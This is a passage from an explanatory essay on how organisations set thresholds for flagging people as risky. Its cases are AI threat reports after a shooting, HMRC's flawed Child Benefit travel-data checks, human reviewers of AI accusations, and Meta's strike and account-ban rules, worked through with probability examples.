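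A single false accusation is just as poor a guide. Angela Lipps's ordeal shows how bad a false positive can be, but not how many real offenders police would miss if they ignored facial recognition.

One bad case can still expose a faulty rule. If a company requires a user to describe the target, means and timing of an attack before reporting them, that rule is a mistake if dangerous people often leave one out, which the company can check against other cases. To limit hindsight bias, it could mix the old Tumbler Ridge messages with similar ones from harmless accounts and ask reviewers who don't recognise them which they would report.

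Outsiders can't yet run that test. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). There may be good privacy reasons to withhold some of the material, but without it outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers applied a bad threshold or misapplied a reasonable one.

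### Who decides what an error costs

The formula's threshold is only as accurate as the costs entered into it. A benefits agency pays for the fraud it misses, while the people it wrongly accuses bear most of the harm of its false positives. Suppose the agency in the first table counts a wrongly paused payment as $50 of staff time, not as $600 of harm to the claimant. Its threshold for pausing payments falls from 60% to 11%, and the woman who is 20% likely to have committed fraud loses her income. A return-on-investment figure, such as the one Britain's tax authority estimated for its benefit checks, also leaves out the harm to claimants if it counts only money saved and spent.

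A task force appointed by California's governor found that staff allowed "fear of fraud to trump all other considerations". An agency that treats a missed fraud as infinitely bad sets its threshold at zero and investigates everyone it can. The task force wanted the department to analyse how each anti-fraud measure would affect all claimants. The Legislative Analyst's Office agreed and advised legislators not to renew the scoring contract. But it warned that a programme with no fraud controls would expose the state and employers to serious losses.

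Lawsuits can quickly change a technology company's incentives. The people an attacker kills may have no connection with the company, so without lawsuits a miss may cost it little. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, now face 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Such claims make misses expensive, while a mistaken report may still lose the company no more than a customer. This pressure can correct a threshold that was too high, but it can just as easily push the threshold too low.

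The Conversation points out that vendors and agencies often set thresholds out of public view. Engineers can plot how many real cases a program catches and how many false alarms it raises at each setting, but they can't learn from the plot how many false alarms people should tolerate. The trade-off is more open in medicine. Medical staff may accept extra false positives from a test for an infectious disease to avoid missing contagious patients, because they then examine the people it identifies.

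Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting threats and doesn't say what happens to conversations that fall below it, though he doesn't think the company should have stayed silent about the threats it reported. Companies could publish the cost ratio they use and the number of errors they find without revealing which words trigger detection. They may fear that publishing their criteria would help dangerous users avoid detection, but these figures wouldn't do that.

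### Harms that seem to have no price

The formula needs only a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other, not a monetary value for either. Many people would reject the exercise if they thought it required one, because no sum seems to express what it is to lose a relative in a shooting, or to be arrested at gunpoint while looking after four grandchildren, as Lipps was. Any threshold already implies such a judgment. An official who insists on 80% certainty is treating a false accusation as four times as bad as a miss, whether or not they have thought about it.

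The judgment can also be rough. If some people think a wrongful penalty is five times as bad as a missed fraud and others think it is twenty times as bad, their thresholds are 83% and 95%. They will disagree about somebody who is 90% likely to be guilty, but they should agree not to penalise the woman whose likelihood of guilt is 20%.

A better objection is that people have a right not to be punished for something they didn't do, and that benefits to everyone else don't override that right. In the earlier example, the probability that the randomly picked prisoner is guilty is well above Blackstone's 91% threshold, but most philosophers who discuss his case would still acquit him. The formula can't explain why, because it gives the same result whether the 99% comes from counting how many prisoners were guilty or from good evidence about him.

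This is a reason to limit what the formula may decide. An organisation could require evidence about the individual's own conduct before any serious sanction, however high the probability, and use the threshold to decide whether that evidence is strong enough. It could also cap the harm to any one person, since a few people can lose a great deal even when the average loss is low. California, for instance, could have ruled that a score alone should not stop anyone's benefits for more than a week, even if longer pauses would have saved money overall.

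## Checks and human review between a flag and a sanction

If a score alone shouldn't stop someone's benefits for long, an agency needs a way to learn more before it acts. It can check another database, ask the person, or have an official review the file. Each takes time or money, and a bad check can make decisions worse.

### When another check is worth making

A further check is worth making when the expected harm of the errors it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose an agency will sanction a flagged person unless a check clears them. Let *p* be the probability that the person is guilty, *a* the share of innocent people the check clears, and *b* the share of guilty people it clears by mistake. As before, C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

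value of the check = (1 − *p*) × *a* × C_FP − *p* × *b* × C_FN

A claimant who is 70% likely to have committed fraud is above the earlier 60% threshold for pausing payments. With the same costs as before ($600 and $400), a check that clears half of innocent people and 5% of guilty ones is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $600 − 0.7 × 0.05 × $400, or $76. The agency should make the check if it costs less than that, including staff time and any money paid to guilty people during the delay.

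A check has no value if its result can't change the decision. If the claimant were 99% likely to be guilty before the same check, passing it would lower that only to 91%, and the agency would still pause the payments.

### What the British travel data recorded

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but they needn't reconfirm their claim until a child turns 16, so a family could emigrate and keep receiving it for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how HMRC tried to find such families using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

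Most of these records came from details that airlines send the government before departure. They show an intention to travel, so they can include people who cancelled or missed the flight. A person who never left has no return flight either, so their record looks the same as an emigrant's. The government doesn't currently collect border-control data when people leave, and its arrivals data weren't on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing.

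HMRC also used only flight data at first, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could seem to have stayed abroad. Families in Northern Ireland often flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the land border, so the Home Office had no record of their return.

*Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, from the Belfast news site The Detail, describes Sharna Vincent, who had booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but was too ill to go. Two years later, HMRC stopped her Child Benefit because she had supposedly left the country. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes another parent, Tina Pearson, who HMRC thought had moved to Spain, though she had no passport and had never been there. Her flag may have come from somebody else's travel record.

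The data were still very informative. HMRC first tried them on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and about 1.1% of the sample were both flagged and ineligible. Among the flagged claimants HMRC investigated, 54% were ineligible. Few records raise a probability that much, but nearly as many of those investigated were eligible as ineligible. The Home Office had told HMRC that it could use the records to start an enquiry but not to settle where anyone lived.

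### From the pilot to the rollout

HMRC ran the pilot from March to December 2024. The Home Office identified 4,262 claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimants were still working in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, immediately suspending payment in each case and asking for proof of residence.

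HMRC judged 61% of the pilot's 3,656 claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But the pilot had stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. HMRC's own evaluation initially counted only 933 as eligible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal.

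The full rollout began in August 2025 with three changes, one of which moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after the suspension. HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of these checks, but they weren't available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. At a workshop in May, operational staff decided to move the check, and nobody formally assessed the risk to claimants.

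The second change was an accident. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period brought in old bookings like Vincent's, and even claims for children who had not been born when the parent was supposedly away.

The third change affected people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). HMRC sent them a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while other travellers got a six-page one. It wanted details that could show whether someone was still entitled to the benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. HMRC hadn't tested the longer letter, which it believes most of the claimants received.

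New enquiries rose from a few hundred a week in early September to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By then claimants were ringing in large numbers, and journalists and members of Parliament were asking questions. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants.

HMRC also trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, which by mid-November had restored 5,327 families' payments. If this check took 15 minutes of staff time at £30 an hour, checking all 23,794 people before suspending any payments would have cost about £178,000, or £34 for each family spared a suspension. Child Benefit for one child is about £117 a month, so the check would have been worth making even if the only harm to each family was a short delay in getting its money. This calculation assumes that everyone the check cleared was eligible. HMRC says the simpler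 check was less robust and favoured the claimant, so some may not have been.

The pilot should also have exposed the problem in Northern Ireland. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that an HMRC official told MPs the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal anything. But in the rollout, 744 of 826 claimants in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible. At that rate, about 126 of the 140 would have been eligible, compared with about 64 at the pilot's average rate. Anyone who broke the results down by region would probably have noticed the difference, unless the payroll check had already removed most of these families.

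### How many suspensions were wrong

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using the number of matches investigated, including those that the payroll check removed.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
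| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The ineligible share fell from 54% to 38%, but the National Audit Office warns that the two figures aren't straightforward to compare. During the rollout HMRC began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, which probably made it easier for ineligible people to pass. The simpler payroll check may have had the same effect. Some of the fall may therefore reflect weaker checking rather than less accurate flags, and it isn't possible to tell from the figures how much.

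In the pilot, the 527 people whom the payroll check removed kept receiving their money, but in the rollout, the 5,327 had already lost theirs. Suspensions of eligible families therefore rose from 34% of matches to at least 59%.

HMRC's chief executive gave newer figures in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July, HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. The false discovery rate for the suspensions was therefore about 61%. An internal document obtained by The Detail had forecast that 64% of the claimants would be ineligible, a false discovery rate of 36%.

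Journalists' earlier figures looked much worse for HMRC. The Detail reported that by the end of November 2025, HMRC had found 63% of the parents eligible and only 4.3% to be claiming wrongly. Both figures came from a minister's answer in Parliament. The 4.3% was a share of all 23,794 cases, including 7,781 that were still open, so it was bound to rise. In January HMRC told MPs it had restored payments to 71% of the claimants, a figure it later revised to about 60%.

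Leaving out the open cases would not have solved the problem, because HMRC closed the easy ones first. It could clear someone in minutes with a payslip, but it generally took months to confirm that a claimant was ineligible. In the corrected figures, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible, a fifth of the eventual share. The first results of any fraud check can mislead in the same way, and they would make the check look too accurate if the agency found its guilty cases first.

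A claimant can also be ineligible without being dishonest. HMRC says most Child Benefit fraud and error arises because people haven't reported a change in their circumstances, and some of them may not have known they had to.

### Claimants who never replied

HMRC's procedure was to end the benefit of anyone who didn't answer, so its count of ineligible claimants includes people who never replied. In January, according to PublicTechnology, Marks said that claimants in 5,600 open cases had not responded to letters, calls or other contact, and that HMRC treated them as having left the country. The table in Marks's September letter shows that ineligible claimants then rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, while eligible ones rose by only 900. Much of the increase in ineligible claimants probably came from people who didn't reply, though the published totals don't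 count them separately.

A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, where former claimants had no reason to look for the questions. A family that has moved abroad probably won't see a letter sent to its old British address, but one that still lives there will usually notice when its money stops. Pearson ignored her letter because she thought it was a scam, then rang HMRC when the payment didn't arrive.

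Some eligible parents may not have replied because they were in hospital, had moved house, or had given up on the 14-page letter. If 5,600 of the people counted as ineligible never replied, and a tenth of those 5,600 were eligible, the true ineligible share would be about 37%, not 39%. If half were eligible, it would be about 27%. HMRC could narrow this range by tracing a random sample of the people who never replied. It could also record "no reply" as a separate outcome, which would let it stop paying without asserting that the family had emigrated.

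### Asking before acting

The person accused often has the best evidence, so asking them is one of the most useful checks an agency can make. The agency should usually ask before imposing a sanction, unless waiting could cause a large loss. A bank that questions a suspected money mule before freezing the account may find that the money has gone. Child Benefit is paid in small, regular amounts, so an agency loses little by waiting a month for a reply.

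An average family's benefit is roughly £170 a month at current rates. If HMRC had waited a month before suspending anyone, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible claimants about £1.6 million more, some of which it could have reclaimed. That is less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved before costs. The wait would have given about 14,400 eligible families a chance to respond while they were still receiving payments.

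People also need to be asked questions they can answer. HMRC asked for return tickets, school letters, bank statements and a summary of medical records. Someone who never travelled has no return ticket, and Vincent compared the task to proving that she wasn't the tooth fairy. An advice organisation suggested that HMRC ask people whether they had made the journey. That question would have covered missed and cancelled flights, and HMRC could have used an honest answer to decide what evidence to request next.

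HMRC's measures of success showed little of the harm to claimants. It tracked the number of ineligible claims and the losses prevented, but couldn't give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring payments. It pointed to few complaints and low compensation, which by April 2026 came to £3,200 for 51 people, or about 22p for each family whose payments it had wrongly suspended. Only people who could show financial loss or distress were compensated, so the total may be low because few people claimed rather than because few were harmed.

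HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different procedure. Staff now do the payroll check first. Claimants then have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and a further month before it makes a final decision. The standard form has 15 questions, and claimants can send evidence online. The travel data now cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week and had a separate team check how staff handled every case.

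By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new procedure and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants, but that share may change a lot as the others close. Even if half of the people contacted turn out to be eligible, most of them should lose only the time it takes to answer a letter.

The payroll check still can't clear people who are self-employed or who live on benefits, and The Detail says they make up most of the cases. Jessica Paine, a self-employed lecturer whose work trip to Mexico fell through, told the site that she had left and re-entered the country three times that year. HMRC said it didn't have that information. It is exploring other sources, including border entry data and its own self-assessment tax records, but hasn't yet found one that reliably improves its judgments about residence.

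The National Audit Office thinks HMRC "should not be deterred by this experience" from using this kind of data matching. HMRC lost an estimated £270 million to Child Benefit fraud and error in 2024–25, and its older methods often missed people who moved abroad without saying so. The main alternative would be to make all 6.9 million families prove their eligibility regularly. The travel data let HMRC leave more than 98% of the pilot's sample alone, which substantially benefits honest families as well as taxpayers.

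However, the savings will probably be smaller than the £366 million over five years that HMRC forecast. Marks now expects less than the £350 million in the government's published estimate. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search for absences over a longer period, this time excluding those that predate the claim. That could find more people who emigrated years ago, but it will also find more old bookings that families can no longer explain, so HMRC would need to ask for evidence that people are likely to have kept.

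### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it hadn't used automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anyone's eligibility. Its staff took each of these steps. Having a person decide may matter legally, but in thousands of cases it didn't protect the claimant from a wrong suspension.

One common explanation for such failures is that people defer to the AI system. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners tend to rely too much on its risk score and to favour familiar patterns of fraud. He sees these as predictable habits of people under pressure, and wants agencies to test how staff use a tool as well as how accurate it is. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often examiners defer.

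People can also wrongly reject an AI's accusations. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether short accounts of real or invented experiences, such as a car accident or an operation, were true. The study had 373 participants after exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks. Each judged ten statements, half of them lies, with the help of what they thought was a lie-detecting AI.

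The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could control its accuracy. One group saw verdicts that were 89% accurate, and the other saw verdicts that were 54% accurate. Each verdict was a point on a scale from −50 (confident that the statement was a lie) to +50 (confident that it was true). Participants answered on the same scale.

People resisted the AI's accusations much more than its favourable verdicts. With the accurate AI, they moved its accusations about 17 points towards "true" on average, but moved its favourable verdicts only about 3 points towards "lie". With the inaccurate AI, the shifts were about 22 and 8 points. The more confident the accusation, the further people moved away from it.

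Part of this last result may come from the scale. An accusation at −50 can only move in one direction, and people who dislike extreme answers will shift it more than an accusation at −10. But the scale is symmetrical, so it can't explain why they treated accusations and favourable verdicts so differently.

Their changes also made the judgments worse. The researchers measured how well each set of scores separated true statements from lies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be chance. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues summarise, a program was right 69% of the time alone, but accuracy fell to chance level when people could adjust or overrule it.

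These participants had little in common with fraud examiners. They faced no penalty for being wrong, and nobody told them what would happen to a person they called a liar. They also tended to overrate people's ability to detect lies. An examiner whose employer counts the frauds found may well be more inclined to accuse. The setting seems to matter even among volunteers. In a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who chose to see an AI's predictions followed its accusations more often than people who were shown the predictions automatically.

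Deferring too much and resisting too much may have the same cause. The participants had only the statement to go on, and people are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies from statements, so they had little basis for deciding which verdicts were wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a system flags 100 people, 40 of them innocent. If a reviewer approves every flag, 40% of the people sanctioned are innocent. Rejecting a fifth of the flags at random spares, on average, 8 innocent people and 12 guilty ones, which leaves that share at 40%. If a reviewer with access to payslips clears 30 of the innocent people and 3 of the guilty, 67 people face a sanction and 10 of them, about 15%, are innocent.

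The payslips can correct the error because the system hadn't seen them. A second official who reads the same travel record will see the same missing return flight and probably also conclude, wrongly, that the person has emigrated. A recent British payslip is good evidence that someone still lives in the country, since people who have emigrated seldom have one.

Reviewers need enough time to use that evidence. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 5,240 enquiries that HMRC opened in its busiest week would have taken about 1,310 hours, a week's work for some 35 full-time staff. An agency that can't provide the staff should open fewer enquiries, as HMRC did when it restarted. If it shortens the reviews instead, it may still be able to say that a person decided each case, but that person will have had little chance to find a mistake.

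Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the flag. Vincent rang the helpline and explained that she had been ill and had worked for the same company for 30 years, but she says the staff weren't interested. The payroll check could have confirmed her employment. Within weeks HMRC allowed staff to accept an explanation over the telephone, which helped honest claimants and probably let some ineligible ones through. A compromise would be to let staff restore payments at once if the explanation is credible, then ask for a document later.

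Permission to disagree with a flag means little if disagreeing counts against the reviewer. When managers measure only fraud found and money saved, an official gets no credit for clearing an innocent family. Managers could also record how many flags each reviewer overturns and how many of those decisions prove right. When more than half of the people flagged are innocent, a reviewer who never overturns a flag may have had an unusually accurate batch of cases, but it is much more likely that the review is not working.

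## Adding up violations in account histories

Besides reviewing individual flags, online platforms have to decide what a series of events shows about a person, and they mostly do this by counting violations. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives users a *strike* for many of the posts it removes and closes accounts that get too many strikes.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) explains most fully how this works. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, and this was the Board's first case about closing an account.

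### How Meta counts strikes

Meta's *Counting strikes* rules out strikes for most violating posts that are more than 90 days old, or more than four years old if the violation is more severe. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as a single strike. All strikes expire after a year, and a successful appeal cancels one immediately.

On Facebook the penalties increase with the number of strikes, as Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out.

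| Strikes | Usual penalty on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

Instagram doesn't have this series of escalating restrictions. Meta told the Board that the only restriction it imposes on Instagram users before closing their accounts is a block on live broadcasting, which lasts longer as violations add up. Both platforms have a separate closure threshold for severe violations. The published rules also conflict, because *Disabling accounts* says a 30-day restriction or even closure can follow after five strikes, while the table puts the 30-day restriction at ten.

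Meta can also close an account for a single violation it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence. The Board calls this the "one and done" approach. Meta may also act on signals such as liking a banned post or belonging to a group that Meta removed for severe violations. These signals are much weaker evidence of what someone did than a post of their own.

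When other users report an account, Meta looks at its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. Such a review can easily miss violations. If an account had 500 posts, two of them threats, a reviewer who read 20 at random would miss both threats 92% of the time. The strike history wouldn't help, because it contains only the violations Meta has already caught.

### How small errors accumulate

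Suppose a platform wrongly gives a strike for one harmless post in 1,000 and closes an account that gets five strikes in a year. If someone makes *n* harmless posts and *q* is the error rate, then:

chance of wrongful closure = 1 − the sum, for *k* = 0 to 4, of C(*n*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts out of *n*, so the sum is the chance of getting four or fewer wrong strikes. Someone who posts 2,000 times a year would get two wrong strikes on average and has about a 5% chance of getting at least five. For someone who posts 200 times a year, the chance of getting at least five is about two in a million. Posting ten times as much makes a wrongful closure about 24,000 times as likely because closure requires five separate errors.

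The error rate in this example is close to the upper limit given in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which says that less than one in every 1,000 items people produced was wrongly removed. The risk of a wrongful strike should be lower, since some removals don't earn a strike and Meta reverses others on appeal.

The same report puts the false discovery rate, the share of removals that were mistakes, at about one in ten. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by the end of June 2026. If each of the five strikes on an account is 91% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.91^5, or 62%. In the other 38% of cases, at least one strike was wrong and the user should still have been below the limit. Most of these users did break the rules several times, but they received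 a penalty meant for people who had broken them more often.

Checking strikes reduces the risk of wrongful closure by much more than it reduces the error rate. If a second review caught nine in ten of the wrong strikes, the error rate would fall to one in 10,000, and the chance of wrongful closure for the person with 2,000 posts would fall from 5% to about two in a million. The platform could avoid most of this work by reviewing strikes only when an account is about to close.

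A higher limit also protects innocent people, but it lets guilty ones continue for longer. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety, that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before a 17th led to suspension. An innocent person may get five wrong strikes through bad luck but almost never 17, so a limit this high gives innocent people very little extra protection while allowing many more violations.

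### Errors that fall on the same people

The calculation assumes *independence*, meaning that a mistake about one post doesn't make a mistake about the same person's next post more likely. In practice, both mistakes may have the same cause. A program that mistakes a friendly word in some dialect for a slur will probably do so whenever the speaker uses that word. A program may also repeatedly misjudge a reporter who has to quote terrorists every week, or a sexual health educator who regularly posts pictures of bodies.

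Suppose the program misjudges five in 1,000 posts from a tenth of users, and about 0.56 in 1,000 posts from everyone else. The average is still one in 1,000.

| Users | Chance of wrongful closure with 200 posts | With 2,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if errors are spread evenly | 2 in a million | 5% |
| The tenth whom the program often misjudges | 0.4% | 97% |
| The other nine-tenths | 1 in 8 million | 0.6% |

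Among people who post 2,000 times, the share who wrongly lose their accounts doubles to about 10%, and about 95% of those who do are in the unlucky tenth. A platform that published only its average error rate would not reveal this.

Human reviewers can make clustered errors too. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) concerns a freelance journalist's Facebook page with about 90,000 followers. One Somali-language reviewer removed the page and four ordinary news posts as hateful conduct. Six reviewers, including the one who had removed the posts, handled the appeals over them, and the removals stood. Meta later blamed fatigue and software that could complete a decision when a moderator stepped away. It also admitted errors in ten other appeals from Somaliland. The four post removals counted as one strike because the reviewer made them together, but they could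 have counted as four if made on different days.

Other complaints concern particular subjects. Down (2025), in *Global*, reports allegations that Meta restricted or removed the accounts of more than 50 organisations, many of them linked to abortion advice or queer content. The Fuller Project reports that Instagram removed The Vulva Gallery, nine years of anatomical drawings by an artist whose work Britain's National Health Service had used for teaching. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, and that critics call this censorship. These cases are what one would expect if Meta's systems treat a topic as a violation, but they can't show whether Meta makes more mistakes about such accounts, since nobody has compared them with similar numbers of posts on other subjects.

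Errors can also cluster in time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Anyone who posted a lot during that period could have collected several strikes from one fault. Counting simultaneous removals as one strike limits this but doesn't help if the same misreading recurs every week.

### What an earlier strike proves

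An old strike is weak evidence that a frequent poster has broken the rules again. If moderators wrongly give a strike to one post in 1,000, 86% of innocent people who post 2,000 times a year would get at least one. Even if every persistent rule-breaker who posts that often had a strike, strikes would be only about 1.2 times as common among them as among the innocent. Among people who post 200 times a year, only 18% of the innocent would have a strike, so the ratio would be about 5.5. A platform could correct for this by counting strikes per 1,000 posts, but then a harasser could lower their rate by adding harmless posts.

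Treating unchecked strikes as evidence can also compound an error. Suppose a moderator removes any post that seems at least 80% likely to break a rule, and multiplies the odds by 2.5 for each earlier strike. A user whose first strike was a mistake writes a post that would be 70% likely to break a rule if judged alone. The old strike raises this to 85%, so the moderator removes the post and adds a second strike. With two strikes, a third post that would be 50% likely to be a violation on its own rises to 86% and is also removed. With three strikes, a fourth post rises from 25% to 84%. Each strike counts both as evidence about later posts and towards the user's total.

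A strike that somebody has properly checked is better evidence, since people who have broken a rule once may be more likely to do it again. Even then, it is safer to judge each post first and use the number of strikes only to choose the penalty. Earlier posts may still help a reviewer interpret a new one. A picture of a target means something different when it comes from someone who has been harassing the victim for months, but a reviewer needs to read the earlier posts, rather than count strikes, to know that.

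Someone who is banned by mistake can then commit a new violation by opening another account, which Meta forbids after a ban. Some users told the Board that they had lost their new accounts for breaking this rule.

### How long a strike should count

If strikes never expire, anyone who posts for long enough will get five by mistake. The table compares an innocent person who posts 2,000 times a year with someone who breaks a rule once a month and is caught half the time. It shows each person's chance of getting five strikes within one period of the stated length, assuming errors are independent.

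| Strikes count for | Innocent person | Monthly rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.4% | 11% |
| One year | 5% | 81% |
| Three years | 71% | More than 99.9% |

On these figures, one year is a reasonable compromise. A six-month limit would spare nearly all the innocent people but also most of the guilty ones. Any fixed limit will also miss some repeat offenders. With a one-year limit, someone whom Meta catches once every 14 weeks would never have more than four current strikes, however many years they continued.

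Letting strikes expire is also a matter of fairness. Like expunging a criminal record, it frees people from answering for what they did, which gives them a reason to improve. Old strikes are also harder to contest, because people forget what they meant and who they were replying to. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) defends a related change, raising strike thresholds, as a better balance between punishing people and educating them. That reasoning is much stronger for a rude comment than for a death threat, so it makes sense to handle credible threats outside the strike count.

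### The ban for threats against a journalist

The account in the Board's June decision had more than 70,000 Instagram followers. Meta referred five of the account's posts to the Board, made between December 2024 and July 2025, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. A third called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, said they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

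Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, who escalated the matter twice. After the first complaint, Meta removed the sexual insult and added a strike, but it missed the threats. It found them only after the second complaint, and then closed the account and others linked to the same user. By then the account had nearly reached the limit for automatic closure. Meta had restricted it ten times in the previous year, seven times for 30 days, but the restrictions only prevented live broadcasts, so the user could still post pictures.

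The Oversight Board upheld the ban and all five removals. It found no sign that the bullseyes were figurative, and thought the large following made violence more likely. The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. Meta might not have known this when he posted the threats, but it could have asked her when she complained. The Board thought the threats themselves justified the ban. It treated his many strikes as relevant because they showed that warnings hadn't changed his behaviour, but it didn't treat them as decisive.

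The Board also had serious concerns about due process. Someone without friends at Meta would have had no way to get the threats removed. The delay was also unfair to the account holder, since quicker penalties might have given him more chances to change. Reviewers had no clear framework for deciding what was egregious, and no penalty between a ban and letting the strikes run their course. The Board suggested long but temporary suspensions where there are mitigating factors, and a read-only period for people who break the rules in ordinary posts.

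More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms, many from people who said they had lost accounts without understanding why. The Board set out five principles for Meta and other platforms:

1. Publish clear rules on account closures, including the strike thresholds and the violations that can close an account at once.
2. Give users detailed reasons, a history of their violations, and information about any part that automation or a government request played. They should still be able to see this after a ban.
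3. Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Let users explain their appeals in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases. Running the same automated process again on the same information is not an effective appeal.
5. Publish figures on account closures, separating single-violation bans from those based on strikes.

Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised initial responses later, according to *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026). Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reports that Meta said it would respond in two months. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, one member, McConnell,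 credits Meta with already addressing some of the problems through an AI support assistant that can explain removals and appeals. In December the Board took another case, about an account closed over its name and profile picture, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

### Wrongful bans for child sexual exploitation

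When a single violation closes an account, one error is enough to cause a wrongful ban, whereas the strike system requires five. Suppose a program wrongly detects child exploitation in one post in a million. Someone who posts 200 times a year would have a 0.02% chance of being wrongly banned that year. That is about 100 times their risk under the strike system, even though the program makes errors 1,000 times less often.

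In 2025 more than 500 users contacted the BBC about lost accounts, often over alleged child exploitation. In the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a former teacher called Ryan describes losing his Instagram account in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator double-checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. In late July Instagram apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again within hours of the BBC asking Meta about his case.

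Woodrow (2025), in *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, describes how Meta removed the accounts of a children's gym in California and of the owner's dog. Another user said Meta rejected his appeal in less than a minute. Meta restored both users' accounts after the television station asked about them, and admitted it had removed them in error. It refused to restore a third person's account, saying the ban was correct without saying what the person had done. In WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram*, one Atlanta mother said she had never posted anything on Instagram. The other lost her accounts after Meta flagged her teenage daughter's. Linking accounts helped Meta stop the man who threatened the journalist, but it can also extend one mistake to other family members' accounts.

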